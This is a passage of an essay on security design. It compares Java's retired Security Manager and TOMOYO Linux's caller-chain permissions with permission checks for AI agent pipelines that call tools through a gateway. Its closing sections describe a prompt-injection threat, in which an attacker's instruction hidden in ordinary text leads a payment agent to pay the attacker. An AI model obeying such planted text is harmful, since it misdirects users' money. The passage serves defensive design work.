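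The end of applets best explains when Java dropped these checks. As long as browsers ran code from strangers, Java's maintainers had a strong reason to keep them. Since the late 1990s, developers had also been able to use the checks to limit the damage from mistakes in ordinary applications, but few did. Once applets were gone, the maintainers were maintaining thousands of checks and grants for very few users.

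Some need for the checks remained, because ordinary programs still include libraries written by strangers. Firmstone opposed the change in *Why JEP 411 Will Have a Negative Impact on Java Security*, defending the principle of least privilege. OpenJDK's account also comes from the people who wanted to stop maintaining the Security Manager, but the reaction to the announcement supports them. Inside Java (2024), a site run by Oracle's Java team, reports almost no feedback after Java 17 marked the Security Manager for removal, and several projects that had supported it, including Tomcat and Ant, dropped that support.

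### TOMOYO Linux

TOMOYO Linux, an optional security module in the Linux kernel, still offers a different check based on a chain of callers. It labels each process with the chain of programs that led to it, and an administrator sets permissions for each chain. A command shell can therefore have different permissions when someone opens it through a remote login than when a web server starts it.

In TOMOYO, the administrator gives permissions to the chain as a whole. TOMOYO does not intersect the rights of the programs in the chain, so a later program can have rights that an earlier one lacks. The label keeps the names of programs in the chain even after they exit. It does not record where data came from, so it would not show that a process had read a false account number from a file written by an unrelated program.

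TOMOYO is still part of Linux kernel version 7.2.2, and its latest change dates from April 2026, according to the kernel's change log (*kernel/linux.git/security/tomoyo, branch v7.2.2*, 2026). Another Linux kernel log lists changes in December 2025 and in January and February 2026, some of them routine, such as a new way of allocating memory throughout the kernel.

TOMOYO may still not be widely used. In a 2024 Linux kernel commit message, a developer complained that Fedora, a popular version of Linux, would not enable it. The developer blamed the expectation that whoever compiles kernel code will also support it. The commit was meant to let users load part of TOMOYO separately, as they can with device drivers from other suppliers, but a patch reverted it in October 2024.

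TOMOYO has probably survived because it takes little work to maintain. Its code has its own folder, and it attaches its checks at standard points that the Linux kernel provides for security modules. Developers of other parts of Linux do not have to write permission grants for TOMOYO, whereas Java's library developers had to write them for the Security Manager.

### The same reasons applied to agents

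Slowness is the weakest reason to avoid these checks in an agent pipeline. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker took about 2.6 microseconds per check, while a model often needs seconds to respond. The delay is no longer negligible if another model does the checking or writes new rules during the task.

The problem with tail calls is also manageable. A harness that condenses an agent's context can keep the current rights in a separate record, and Clements and Felleisen's table suggests that this record can stay small no matter how long the chain gets. The record would be enough to decide whether to allow a call, but an investigator would still need the full chain to find out what went wrong.

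The checks should be easier to maintain than they were in Java, at least when all tool calls pass through one gateway. The gateway can make the checks in one place, much as TOMOYO does, so agent developers do not have to add their own. Someone still has to describe each tool, decide which arguments are safe, and update the descriptions whenever a tool changes.

Writing the policy will probably be harder for agents than it was for Java. Li and Le Thanh could analyze a program because its code determined which operations it might perform. An agent chooses its tool calls based on text that does not exist when the company writes the policy. A language model can draft rules for each request, but they can be wrong. To avoid interruptions, developers can also give agents every permission. Anthropic found that many users had approved broad classes of commands in advance, which suggests that this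 already happens.

The chain check also brings back Java's problem with libraries, because an agent that delegates a task needs the permissions of every agent after it in the chain. This gives companies a reason to broaden every agent's scope, unless they use restricted tokens instead.

Incomplete adoption could also prevent these checks from working. Mullan and Buckley say that most Java applications and libraries do not work if other code turns on the Security Manager. An agent pipeline could fail similarly if one agent does not pass on the chain or uses a tool that nobody has described. The gateway would then have to refuse legitimate work or let the call through unchecked. Companies under pressure to keep the pipeline running would probably let it through. Authorization is already optional in the Model Context Protocol, and the common agent packages leave it to developers.

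Malicious data is a more serious problem for agents than it was for Java. Java's developers added filters that reject dangerous objects before a program loads them. A payment service can similarly reject an account number that is not in the supplier register. But ordinary text has no comparable filter, because an attacker's instruction can look just like a sentence the agent needs to read.

The end of applets is not a reason to drop these checks for agents. Browsers could stop running applets and still display web pages, but an agent that handles mail has to read what strangers write. Containers can't replace permission checks for agents either. A container around the payment agent has to let it connect to the bank, and the agent uses the same connection to pay the real supplier in version C and the attacker in version B.
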